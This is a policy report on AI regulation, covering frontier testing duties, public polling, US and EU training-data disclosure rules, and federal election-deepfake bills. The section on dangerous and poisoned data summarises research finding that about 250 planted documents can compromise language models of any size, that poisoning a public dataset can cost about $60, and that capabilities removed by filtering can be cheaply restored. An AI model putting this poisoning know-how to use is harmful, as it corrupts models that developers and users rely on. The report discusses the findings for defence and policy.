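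Anthropic used to favor a federal transparency standard. In June, Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear enough to require binding regulation. The summer's incidents make it harder to argue that the technology is too young for rules, but they don't refute Ball's point that fixed rules go out of date.

### What Europe's duties have produced

The European Union already makes testing compulsory. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in most American bills. The developer must evaluate such a model, test it adversarially and document the results. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine a developer for breaking them until August 2026.

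The most visible result so far is a common set of documents. Most of the leading American developers signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, and Khan recommends the code's disclosure format to Congress as a starting point. The duties were in force during the break-ins of 2026 and didn't prevent them, but this doesn't prove much because the act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption probably covers the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge whether the threat of fines changes how developers test.

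### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls in 2026 found large majorities for stricter rules, but the pollsters asked about different things. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two-thirds of people wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. Someone worried only about children's chatbots could have answered "more", so the result doesn't show support for testing frontier models.

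Other polls came closer. In June, 68% of Americans supported a "formal review process" for advanced models, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) reports that a July survey found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" may have raised that number, since it removes the worry that the other party would be in charge.

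People also seem willing to accept some delay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Congress can't infer from this whether voters would accept a six-month wait for a particular model, or which officials they would trust to impose it. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate AI.

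## What would developers have to disclose about training data?

The frontier safety bills would do little for a novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books. The U.S. House text of the July FRONTIER Act lists eleven subjects that a developer's public report on a new model must cover, and training data isn't one of them.

The December bills also appear to impose no training-data duty. Hashim and colleagues mention none in their comparison of SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE sponsors' November announcement, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, doesn't mention training data either. Jacobs and Beyer already sponsor a separate disclosure bill, H.R. 8094, and Schiff sponsors two others, the CLEAR Act and the TRAIN Act, so the three are probably keeping the subjects apart on purpose.

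Two disclosure rules are already in force, one in California and one in the European Union. They and the three bills differ mainly in how much developers must disclose. California requires a general summary, and H.R. 8094 might require little more. The EU requires a list of the main sources. The CLEAR Act would require a list of individual works, and the TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner demand a company's records about her own works. None of the three bills had become law by early December, and they face the same 3 January deadline as the safety bills.

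### California's general summary

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of any size that offer Californians a generative AI system, free or paid, that was released in 2022 or later. It exempts only systems whose sole purpose is protecting security, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies.

The developer must post documentation on its website. The law's text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items, which cover:

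- where the data came from, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data;
- what the datasets contain, including the number and types of data points, and whether there is any personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- what the developer did with the data, including how it serves the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or changed it, when the developer first used it, and whether it generated synthetic data (artificial data modeled on real examples).

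The law requires only a "high-level summary of the datasets", and a developer can apparently give one answer covering all its datasets. A company that licensed one newspaper and pirated everything else could truthfully write that its data includes copyrighted material and that it licensed some of its datasets.

The text also sets no penalty and doesn't specify who enforces it. xAI has sued to overturn the law, partly because it doesn't define terms such as "datasets", according to the encyclopedia entry *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*.

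### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

H.R. 8094 would create a national disclosure rule and leave most of the details to the FTC. Beyer introduced it on 26 March 2026 with Jacobs and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill applies to foundation models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained on broad data, usually with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Under U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a company is covered if it provides a foundation model that meets any one of four tests:

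- it performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumer protection, civil rights or public health, among other things, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who use it through another company's product;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning.

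A model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the compute threshold, would therefore be covered if it had 11 million monthly users. Including a test based on users suits copyright better than using a compute threshold alone. The test based on risky tasks is much vaguer, and a company might not know whether it applied. The FTC would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that it was covered before taking enforcement action.

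The FTC would have a year to write the rules, which would have to require each company to disclose a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training data sources, how it collects data, and a broad description of the data's size and composition. The company would also have to say whether it collects and keeps what users type into the model. Other required disclosures, such as the computing power used and how the model handles risky questions about weapons, medicine or elections, have little to do with training data.

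Some of this information would be public, and some would go only to the FTC. The company would post the public part on its website in a form consumers can read. The FTC would publish similar information on a central site in a machine-readable format. A company could meet some or all of its duties through a system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model. The FTC could keep other submissions private, including personal data and details that would weaken the model's cybersecurity if published.

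The bill lets companies redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, it doesn't list trade secrets as a reason, so a company couldn't redact a dataset's name just to keep it from competitors. But the FTC-only category also covers "sensitive" information, which the bill doesn't define, and the FTC might decide that this includes commercial secrets.

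The bill exempts a "fully open-source model" but doesn't define that term either. If it means a model whose developer has published the training data along with the code and weights, the exemption is harmless, because anyone can already inspect the data. If publishing the weights is enough, a company could do that and keep its data secret. The download test suggests that the sponsors meant the narrower definition, since they probably wouldn't have included the test if every downloadable model were exempt.

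The FTC would enforce the rules like its existing rules on unfair or deceptive practices, with the penalties under the FTC Act. Small businesses and those less than a year old would get a three-month grace period. The bill would give authors no right to sue. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the FTC took the full year, the rules would apply from the end of March 2028.

### The EU's list of sources

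The EU's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is the form companies must use. American companies that offer models in Europe have to fill it in, and open-source developers aren't exempt.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't reasonably recover the information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't publish a summary have been liable to fines since August 2026. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

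The required detail depends on where the data came from:

- Public datasets: the name of each large one, with a link. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or video, that the company used.
- Commercially licensed data: whether the company used any, and of what type.
- Other private datasets from third parties: names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description.
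- Material the company crawled from the web: the crawler's name and behavior, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- User data: whether the company trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services.
- Synthetic data: the name of any model on the market that produced it.

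The company must also describe how it respected website owners' objections to data mining and what it did to remove illegal content. It has to give the size of its training data only as a broad range. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), so one dataset in that range could be 10,000 times the size of another.

The Commission requires so little disclosure about licensed data because it wants to protect trade secrets and reasons that the owners who signed the licenses already know about them. That reasoning holds for a newspaper that licensed its archive, but not for a freelance reporter who wrote for the newspaper and never saw the contract.

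The template doesn't require companies to list individual works, because the Commission decided that such a list would go beyond a "summary". The owner of a website outside the top 10% can ask a company whether it used her pages, but the Commission only recommends that the company answer. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but won't investigate whether it used a particular book.

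### The CLEAR Act's list of works

The CLEAR Act would require that missing list. Sens. Adam Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 10 February 2026 (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators’ Work*, 2026). Schiff had introduced a similar bill in the House in 2024. The 2026 bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and AIP's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action as of April.

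The *CLEAR Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require anyone who trains or releases a generative model to send the Register of Copyrights a notice summarizing "each copyrighted work in the training dataset". If the dataset is publicly available online, the notice would have to include its address. The Register would put every notice in a public database. The bill has no size threshold and no exemption for open-source models.

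It covers only works registered with the Copyright Office, along with some older sound recordings. American copyright begins when someone writes a work down, and registration is optional, so most blog posts and online comments would never appear in a notice. A developer would still have to identify which pages in its crawl contained registered works.

The notice would be due at least 30 days before the developer released the model or used it commercially, even internally. For older models, it would be due 30 days after the Register issued regulations. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, it would take effect on 30 June, the regulations would be due by 27 December, and notices for existing models would follow by late January 2028. The timing for new models needs fixing, because a developer releasing a model on 15 July 2027 would owe a notice by 15 June, before the law took effect and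 perhaps six months before the form was available.

A copyright owner could sue a company that used her work without filing a notice. The court could make the company pay her legal fees and a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure to file, though the penalty would go to the Copyright Office. It is unclear whether a company that filed no notice for a model trained on 500,000 registered books has failed once or 500,000 times. Counting each book would bring the penalty to at least $2.5 billion, but the bill caps the total at $2.5 million a year, which Larkfield, the invented company, earns in about 11 hours.

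The court could also order the company to stop using the work until it files the notice. This would worry a developer more than the fine, because it can't easily remove one novel from a finished model. But to get any of these remedies, the novelist would first have to show that the company used her book, and she is relying on the notice to find that out.

### The TRAIN Act's records on demand

The TRAIN Act would let her find out without waiting for a notice or filing a lawsuit. Its Senate sponsors are Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, along with Schiff, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The process resembles the one copyright owners use in internet piracy cases, according to Publishers Weekly's *Senate Bill Tries Again to Make AI Training Transparent* (2025). U.S. Congress' *TRAIN Act* (2025) sets it out:

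1. The copyright owner, or someone acting for her, writes a subpoena addressed to the developer.
2. She swears that she believes in good faith that the developer trained a generative model on her work, and that she will use the records only to protect her rights.
3. She files both documents with the clerk of any federal district court. If they are in order, the clerk must sign the subpoena.
4. The developer must "expeditiously" give her copies of the works it used, or records that identify them with certainty.

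No judge reviews the request, and the copyright owner doesn't need evidence, only an honest belief that the developer trained on her work. If she acts in bad faith, the court can penalize her. She can get records only about her own works and can't share them without permission, so the public generally wouldn't see them. The bill doesn't require copyright registration, so a blogger who never registered her posts could use it too.

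If the developer doesn't comply, a court would presume that it copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The ordinary penalties for ignoring a subpoena would also apply. The presumption covers only the copying, so the developer could still argue that the copying was lawful. The bill doesn't require developers to keep records of their training data, and it is unclear what would happen to a developer that had deleted its records.

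Welch introduced the bill on 24 July 2025, after an earlier attempt in November 2024. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *TRAIN Act* (2025) listed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 7209, on 22 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*. The House version was with the House Judiciary Committee in May.

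### One model under all five rules

Suppose Larkfield trains a model on web pages it crawled with its own software, a newspaper archive it licensed, a free package of 500,000 pirated books it downloaded, and synthetic text it generated with a rival's model. The table shows what an outsider would learn if Larkfield answered honestly but volunteered nothing.

| | AB 2013 | H.R. 8094 | EU template | CLEAR Act | TRAIN Act |
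|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | A general description, the dates, and that some data is under copyright | A summary of the sources and how Larkfield collected the data | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site and the top 10% of domains | Any registered works on the pages | A site owner can learn about her own pages |
| Licensed newspaper archive | That Larkfield bought or licensed some data; perhaps the owner's name | A summary; the FTC decides whether to require names | That Larkfield licensed some text, but not from whom | Each registered article | The newspaper can learn about its own articles |
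| Pirated books | That some data is under copyright; perhaps the source | A summary; the FTC decides whether to require names | The package's name and a link, if it counts as large | Each registered book, and the package's address if it is still online | An author can learn about her own books |
| Synthetic text | That Larkfield used synthetic data | Probably a general mention | The rival model's name | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

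A novelist whose book is in the pirated package would learn the least from California's law. Larkfield could tell her that it used some copyrighted material, which she had probably assumed. Under the CLEAR Act, she could search for her book if she had registered it. But the notice wouldn't have to include how Larkfield got each book, so unless it gave the package's address, she couldn't tell whether Larkfield had used a pirated copy or bought one. Under the TRAIN Act, she would get a firm answer, but only about her own book.

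What she learned from the EU template would depend on how Larkfield collected the rest of its data. The package appears to count as a public dataset, because a third party compiled it and anyone can download it for free. If it is the only public dataset Larkfield used, it makes up 100% of the public-dataset total, and Larkfield must name it.

Now suppose Larkfield gets its web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, instead of crawling them itself. That adds, say, 5 trillion tokens of public text. At 100,000 words each, the books come to about 67 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the new total. This is below the 3% threshold, so Larkfield can describe them in general terms, such as "English-language books". It also no longer has to list any domains, because the template requires that list only for pages a company or its contractor collected. Larkfield would have to name Common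 Crawl, but it would disclose much less than before, even though the model's training text would be largely the same.

The EU template is more useful for synthetic text. If the rival trained its own model on pirated novels, Larkfield's model may have learned from them indirectly, though Larkfield never had a copy. Larkfield's CLEAR notice wouldn't list those novels, and a TRAIN subpoena to Larkfield would produce no record of them. The EU template requires Larkfield to name the rival's model and link to its summary, if there is one, so the novelist would at least know which company to ask.

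## What would training-data disclosure achieve, and what would it cost?

Other people besides novelists might want to know what a model was trained on. A patient might want to know whether a company used her posts on a medical forum, a hospital whether the training data included the exam the model passed, and a safety official whether the company removed papers on making viruses more dangerous. A single document can't easily answer all these questions, because they require different amounts of detail.

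### What each purpose needs

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the least disclosure that would serve each of several goals. It distinguishes documents that describe a dataset from access to the data, which can mean the whole dataset, a sample, or just a yes-or-no answer about whether it contains a particular item. The first four rows of the table draw on this scheme, and the last is based on the filtering experiments described below.

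| Purpose | Would a general summary be enough? | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing copyright | No | A yes-or-no answer about a particular work, and a record of how the company got it |
| Finding personal data | Only to learn that there is some | A yes-or-no answer about a particular person |
| Studying bias | Only to learn what kinds of source the company used | A large random sample, or all the data |
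| Detecting benchmark questions | Only to learn how the company tried to exclude them | A search of the data for the questions |
| Judging whether the company removed dangerous material | No | An account of what it removed, and tests of the finished model |

Almost any model trained on the web has learned from some copyrighted works, so asking only whether the training data includes such works is nearly useless for copyright purposes. A case before the EU's highest court, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, shows what happens to an owner who can't get a more specific answer. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser treated the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He accepted the questions about Gemini's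 answers, since the chatbot had presumably used the articles to write them. The opinion doesn't bind the court.

A summary of training data is more useful for personal data. Someone who reads that a company trains on its users' conversations can switch to another product, though she can't tell whether her old posts were already used. A tool that let the public search the data would create a new problem, because a stranger could use it to find out whether she had ever posted on a medical forum, so the company would have to verify the identity of anyone who searched.

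Disclosure helps least with studying bias. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since a developer can give some examples more weight during training. Someone worried that a model treats job applicants unfairly would learn more by testing it on matched applications than by reading about its data.

Disclosure is easiest for benchmark questions. If a model was trained on a test's questions, its score partly measures memory, which weakens any capability evaluation that relies on that score. The company can search its training data for the questions and publish how many it finds without revealing anything else. But no company adequately reported this overlap in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking of developers.

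Outsiders can't reliably work any of this out by questioning the finished model. A model can memorize a passage without repeating it, and it can also produce a passage word for word that wasn't in its training data by piecing together fragments it learned elsewhere. If the novelist can't get a chatbot to recite her book, the company may still have used it.

### What a lawsuit uncovered

So far, copyright owners have learned the most about training data through litigation. When three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had already acknowledged using a public dataset that included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Case records later showed that it had also downloaded about seven million copies from two larger pirate libraries.

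In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The settlement covered books from the two libraries, so the payments depended on sources that the lawsuit had revealed.

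The effect of earlier disclosure would have depended on its form. The authors would have learned nothing new from a California-style statement that the data included copyrighted works. If Anthropic had published a list of works when it released Claude in 2023, they could have sued more than a year earlier. But even a complete list of training data could have omitted relevant copies, because Alsup's ruling against Anthropic concerned the copies it kept, including some it hadn't used for training.

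Disclosure's larger effect might have come before any lawsuit, because a company that knows it must name its sources has a reason to choose lawful ones. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books, and Judge Alsup found that lawful.

### What existing duties have produced

OpenAI and Anthropic did not name any dataset or source in their disclosures under California's law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Both wrote that their data may include copyrighted material and personal information. They described where the data came from only in broad categories, such as public information and data from partners and users. These statements probably satisfy the law, which requires only a "high-level summary".

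A developer can also safely answer "may include" whether or not it's true. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, where companies began listing sesame more often after allergen warnings for it became compulsory. They were less likely to be penalized for listing too much than for leaving something out.

California's penalties are weak too. Shen and colleagues expect the state to enforce the law through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Even at the maximum, fines would match the Anthropic settlement only after 600,000 violations. A company that had used pirated books might therefore save money by breaking the disclosure law. Private parties could sue under the same statute, but they would have to show that the failure to disclose had cost them money, and they couldn't collect the fines.

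The EU requires much more disclosure, but at first most leading companies did not publish the required summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the requirement took effect. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Tech Policy Press (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suggested that companies were taking advantage of the one-year delay before the Commission could impose fines.

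Summaries published since then support that explanation. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the researchers work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began. Its running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, with summaries still missing for 46 models. Some of the increase comes from new models, but all six companies that had published nothing in January now appear on the list.

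The lab grades each summary on how fully it answers the template (transparency) and how much a reader could do with the answers (usefulness). OpenAI's summaries get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Google's C+ and C, Meta's C and D+, and most of Anthropic's C and D+. Pleias, a small developer of open models, gets A+ for both. The lab treats optional questions as compulsory, so a C doesn't prove that a company broke the law. A company can also score well because it has little to disclose. Bria AI does so with a model it trained only on licensed data, about which the template has very few questions.

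The summaries' omissions are better evidence than their grades. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the top domains. Most said they had used Common Crawl but not which edition, so nobody could check which pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block the crawlers.

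The EU can still press developers for better answers. Its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). So far, the threat of fines has led developers to produce many more documents, but not the most useful details.

Voluntary disclosure has produced even less. In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 items, of which 34 concern what goes into a model, including 20 on training data. The average company met 9.2 of the 34. IBM met all of them, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each met at most three, and Midjourney and Mistral met none.

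The average total score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall probably exaggerates the change in transparency, because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new items in 2025 and kept only nine unchanged. According to the 2025 edition, companies tended to score poorly on training data in all three years.

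### Dangerous and poisoned data

The safety case for disclosure partly concerns what a company leaves out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dual-use biology (knowledge that could help with medicine or weapons) before training language models. The models kept their general abilities and remained resistant to learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps can undo the refusals that a developer trains into a finished model.

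In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this protection over ten thousand steps would still cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing the viral data made the models worse at working with viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

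The filter also worked unevenly. In the largest model, most of the decline in performance came from a single family, the retroviruses, while predictions about mutations hardly worsened for the family that includes influenza. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had removed every viral protein from its training data, and an official still wouldn't know which abilities the model had lost. The official would need test results and, for a model that anyone can download, an estimate of what it would cost to restore those abilities.

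The EU template wouldn't give her either. The only removals it asks about are those of illegal content, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, and most virology is legal.

Disclosure could also help people deal with poisoned data, which is material planted to corrupt a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents compromised them all to a similar degree. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, the 250 would make up about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest. The result may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger, but developers can no longer assume that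 a huge dataset will dilute a few poisoned documents.

A list of training-data sources would help defenders after a data-poisoning attack. If a security firm found planted files in a public code archive, customers could check which models were trained on that archive. An attacker could use the same list to choose where to plant the next files. Poisoning can be cheap when the dataset is well known. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one public image collection at about $60.

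A list of training sources is more useful to an attacker if it names sources the attacker couldn't have guessed. Attackers can already guess that a company uses Common Crawl, but they may not know that it relies on a small chemistry forum. A company could publish its large, obvious sources and give the full list only to a regulator. Publishing the full list only after training ends would protect less, because the next model will probably use many of the same sources.

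### What developers say it would cost

Developers object mainly that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, invite lawsuits and require them to identify an enormous number of works. These objections are much stronger against a list of every book than against a two-page summary.

Companies regard their choice, mixture and treatment of training data as core intellectual property, according to a Goodwin law firm analysis that PYMNTS cites. The loss of these trade secrets is a serious objection to publishing the mixture. Suppose a company spends $50 million on experiments and finds that doubling the share of mathematics in its training data makes its model better at programming. A rival that could read the proportions would get that result for free.

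Naming one novel in the training data reveals almost nothing to a rival. A complete public list would reveal more, because a rival could count the works of each kind and estimate their proportions. A summary as general as California's reveals very little, even though, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out, that state's law has no exemption for trade secrets.

Letting companies file confidentially, as the House bill H.R. 8094 would for some information, answers most of this objection. A regulator could use the filings to check a company's public claims, but authors would still need a way to ask about their own books. IBM's perfect score on the index's 34 items suggests that some companies can disclose a great deal and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, which have more to lose if a rival copies their methods.

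The worry about rivals abroad is a version of the same objection, because a Chinese developer could study an American company's list while publishing nothing itself. A rule that covers everyone who offers a model in the United States would reduce that imbalance. The EU's rule covers everyone who offers a model there, and the Dublin lab's tracker now includes summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. But an American rule would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that has no American office and whose model anyone can download. Confidential filing is the better protection if the agency can keep the files secure.

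AI companies have reason to fear that disclosing training data will lead to lawsuits, as the Anthropic settlement shows. Any disclosure detailed enough to help a copyright owner carries this risk. The risk alone is a poor reason to keep owners uninformed, since a company that followed the law should eventually win. But the possibility of losing can make a company settle even when it has a good defense. Federal law generally sets minimum damages of $750 per infringed work, so losing a case over 500,000 registered books could cost a company at least $375 million.

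A safe harbor (legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions) could help, and California's law has none. Congress could protect a company that leaves out a book by mistake despite a careful search. It could also say that listing a work isn't an admission of infringement. A safe harbor that covered the copying itself would go much further, because it would take away the claim that disclosure was supposed to help authors bring.

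Developers object to the cost and complexity of identifying tens of millions of works, according to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026). This objection applies mainly to listing works. It applies to summarizing them only when a company no longer has good records of its older data, and the EU already makes allowance for that.

Identifying the works in a training dataset is manageable for books, which have titles, named authors and usually identification numbers. The Anthropic settlement included a searchable list of the roughly 480,000 titles it covered. A photograph copied onto 50 websites may have no title, named author or identification number. It is also unclear what should count as using a work. A dataset might contain three paragraphs of a novel quoted in a review, or an unauthorized translation that a search for the original words would miss.

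Suppose software could match 99% of 20 million works, and a person needed five minutes for each of the remaining 200,000. That would take almost 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for eight people. Larkfield, the invented company, could easily afford this, but a university laboratory might not be able to. The CLEAR Act has no size threshold, so it would apply to both in the same way.

Thresholds would exempt the laboratory, and H.R. 8094 has other provisions that would reduce the work of disclosure. Under the bill, the FTC would give small companies a template, sample guidance and meetings with a technical expert. A company that built its product on another covered model could link to that model's disclosure and describe only its own significant changes.

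Sampling is another way to avoid a full list. An inspector who read 3,000 randomly chosen documents could estimate the share in English to within about two percentage points. That would be enough to catch a badly misleading summary and would help people who study bias, but it wouldn't help with anything rare. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 260 million, the inspector would have about a 0.3% chance of finding even one. The chance of finding a particular novel would be even lower.

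Sampling also requires an agency willing to keep doing it. Shen and colleagues write that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products were mislabeled for vitamin A and C content. Federal regulators later stopped verifying labels this way.

A lookup service would suit authors better than a summary or a public list. A novelist could enter her book's title and learn whether the company had trained on it, and the company would have to identify only the works people asked about. Shen and colleagues warn that even this could be expensive and might reveal how a company prepares its data. They found no current policy that requires such a service. The subpoenas proposed in the TRAIN Act would do something similar.

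A company's "no" would still be hard to trust. Shen and colleagues note that checking it requires access to the actual training data, so the company would have to keep that data and let an inspector search it.

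## What would federal rules on election deepfakes require, and of whom?

People who fake a candidate's voice usually use software that someone else built. Congress could therefore regulate the company that built the software, the person who spreads the recording, the campaign that pays to show it, or the platform that carries it. The four main election bills regulate people who spread fakes and people who pay for political ads, but none puts a duty on frontier developers.

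### What federal law already covers

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only sexual images. Publishing a fake sexual image of an adult without that person's consent can bring up to two years in prison, and the 48-hour removal rule for platforms has applied since 19 May 2026. A candidate could use the act against a fake sexual picture, but the publisher could argue that the picture was a matter of public concern and therefore outside the criminal ban.

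On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one in a call to their mobile phone. Even an accurate reminder to vote can break the rule if an AI voice reads it without that consent.

The FEC enforces a ban on misrepresentation in federal campaigns. A candidate, or someone working for one, may not fraudulently claim to act for another candidate on a matter that damages that candidate. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule on AI and instead issued an interpretation confirming that the ban applies whatever technology the person uses. But the ban doesn't cover a prankster with no link to a campaign. It also may not cover a campaign that posts a fake of its opponent on its own account, since the campaign isn't obviously claiming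 to act for the opponent.

### The fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in an imitation of President Biden's voice. It suggested that they stay home and save their vote for November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted that he had arranged it, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Four legal consequences followed:

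- Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024).
- The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for disguising the number the calls came from.
- New Hampshire charged him with impersonating a candidate and with voter suppression, which carries up to seven years in prison. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports.
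- The League of Women Voters and three people who got the call sued him. He didn't defend the case, and a federal court ordered him to pay the three voters $22,500.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That's the point* presents the case as proof that existing law is enough, which is only half right. Investigators found Kramer, and the FCC punished him under rules unrelated to AI, but the prosecutors lost. Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned it, and that he hadn't impersonated a candidate because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden wasn't on the ballot. Jurors don't have to explain a verdict, and this one may reflect the oddities of that primary more than a gap in the law.

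The FCC could also act only because Kramer had used the telephone and not a social network.

### People who spread a fake

Two bills would cover anyone who knowingly distributes certain fakes, whether or not that person works for a campaign. The U.S. Senate's *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4774, protects the voting process and doesn't deal with fakes of candidates. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, introduced it on 11 June with four Democratic colleagues. It would ban the distribution of:

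- AI-generated text, images, audio or video with materially false information about when, where or how to vote, or who is eligible, if the distributor knows it is false and wants to stop someone from voting;
- AI-generated fakes of election officials, including volunteer poll workers, if the distributor knows they are false and intends to harass or intimidate the official or deter someone from voting.

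News organizations could show this material if they made clear that it was false. The bill has no exception for satire, but comedians wouldn't break it unless they were trying to keep people from voting or to harass an official. The ban covers only AI-generated material, so a text message with the wrong polling hours would be illegal if a chatbot wrote it but not covered by the bill if a person did, even though both would mislead voters equally.

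Only the US attorney general could sue, and only for a court declaration or an order to stop. A voter who received a fake message would therefore depend on an appointee of a president whose party might have gained from it. An order to stop is of little use once the calls have gone out, which casts doubt on the suggestion in Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI-generated election deception* that the bill would make it easier for federal authorities to stop conduct like the Biden call. That call also only implied its false claim, so a court would have to read "save your vote" as a false statement about eligibility, namely that someone who voted in January couldn't vote again in November.

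The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), H.R. 5272, would ban anyone from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025, and three of its four cosponsors are Republicans, according to LegisLetter's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2026).

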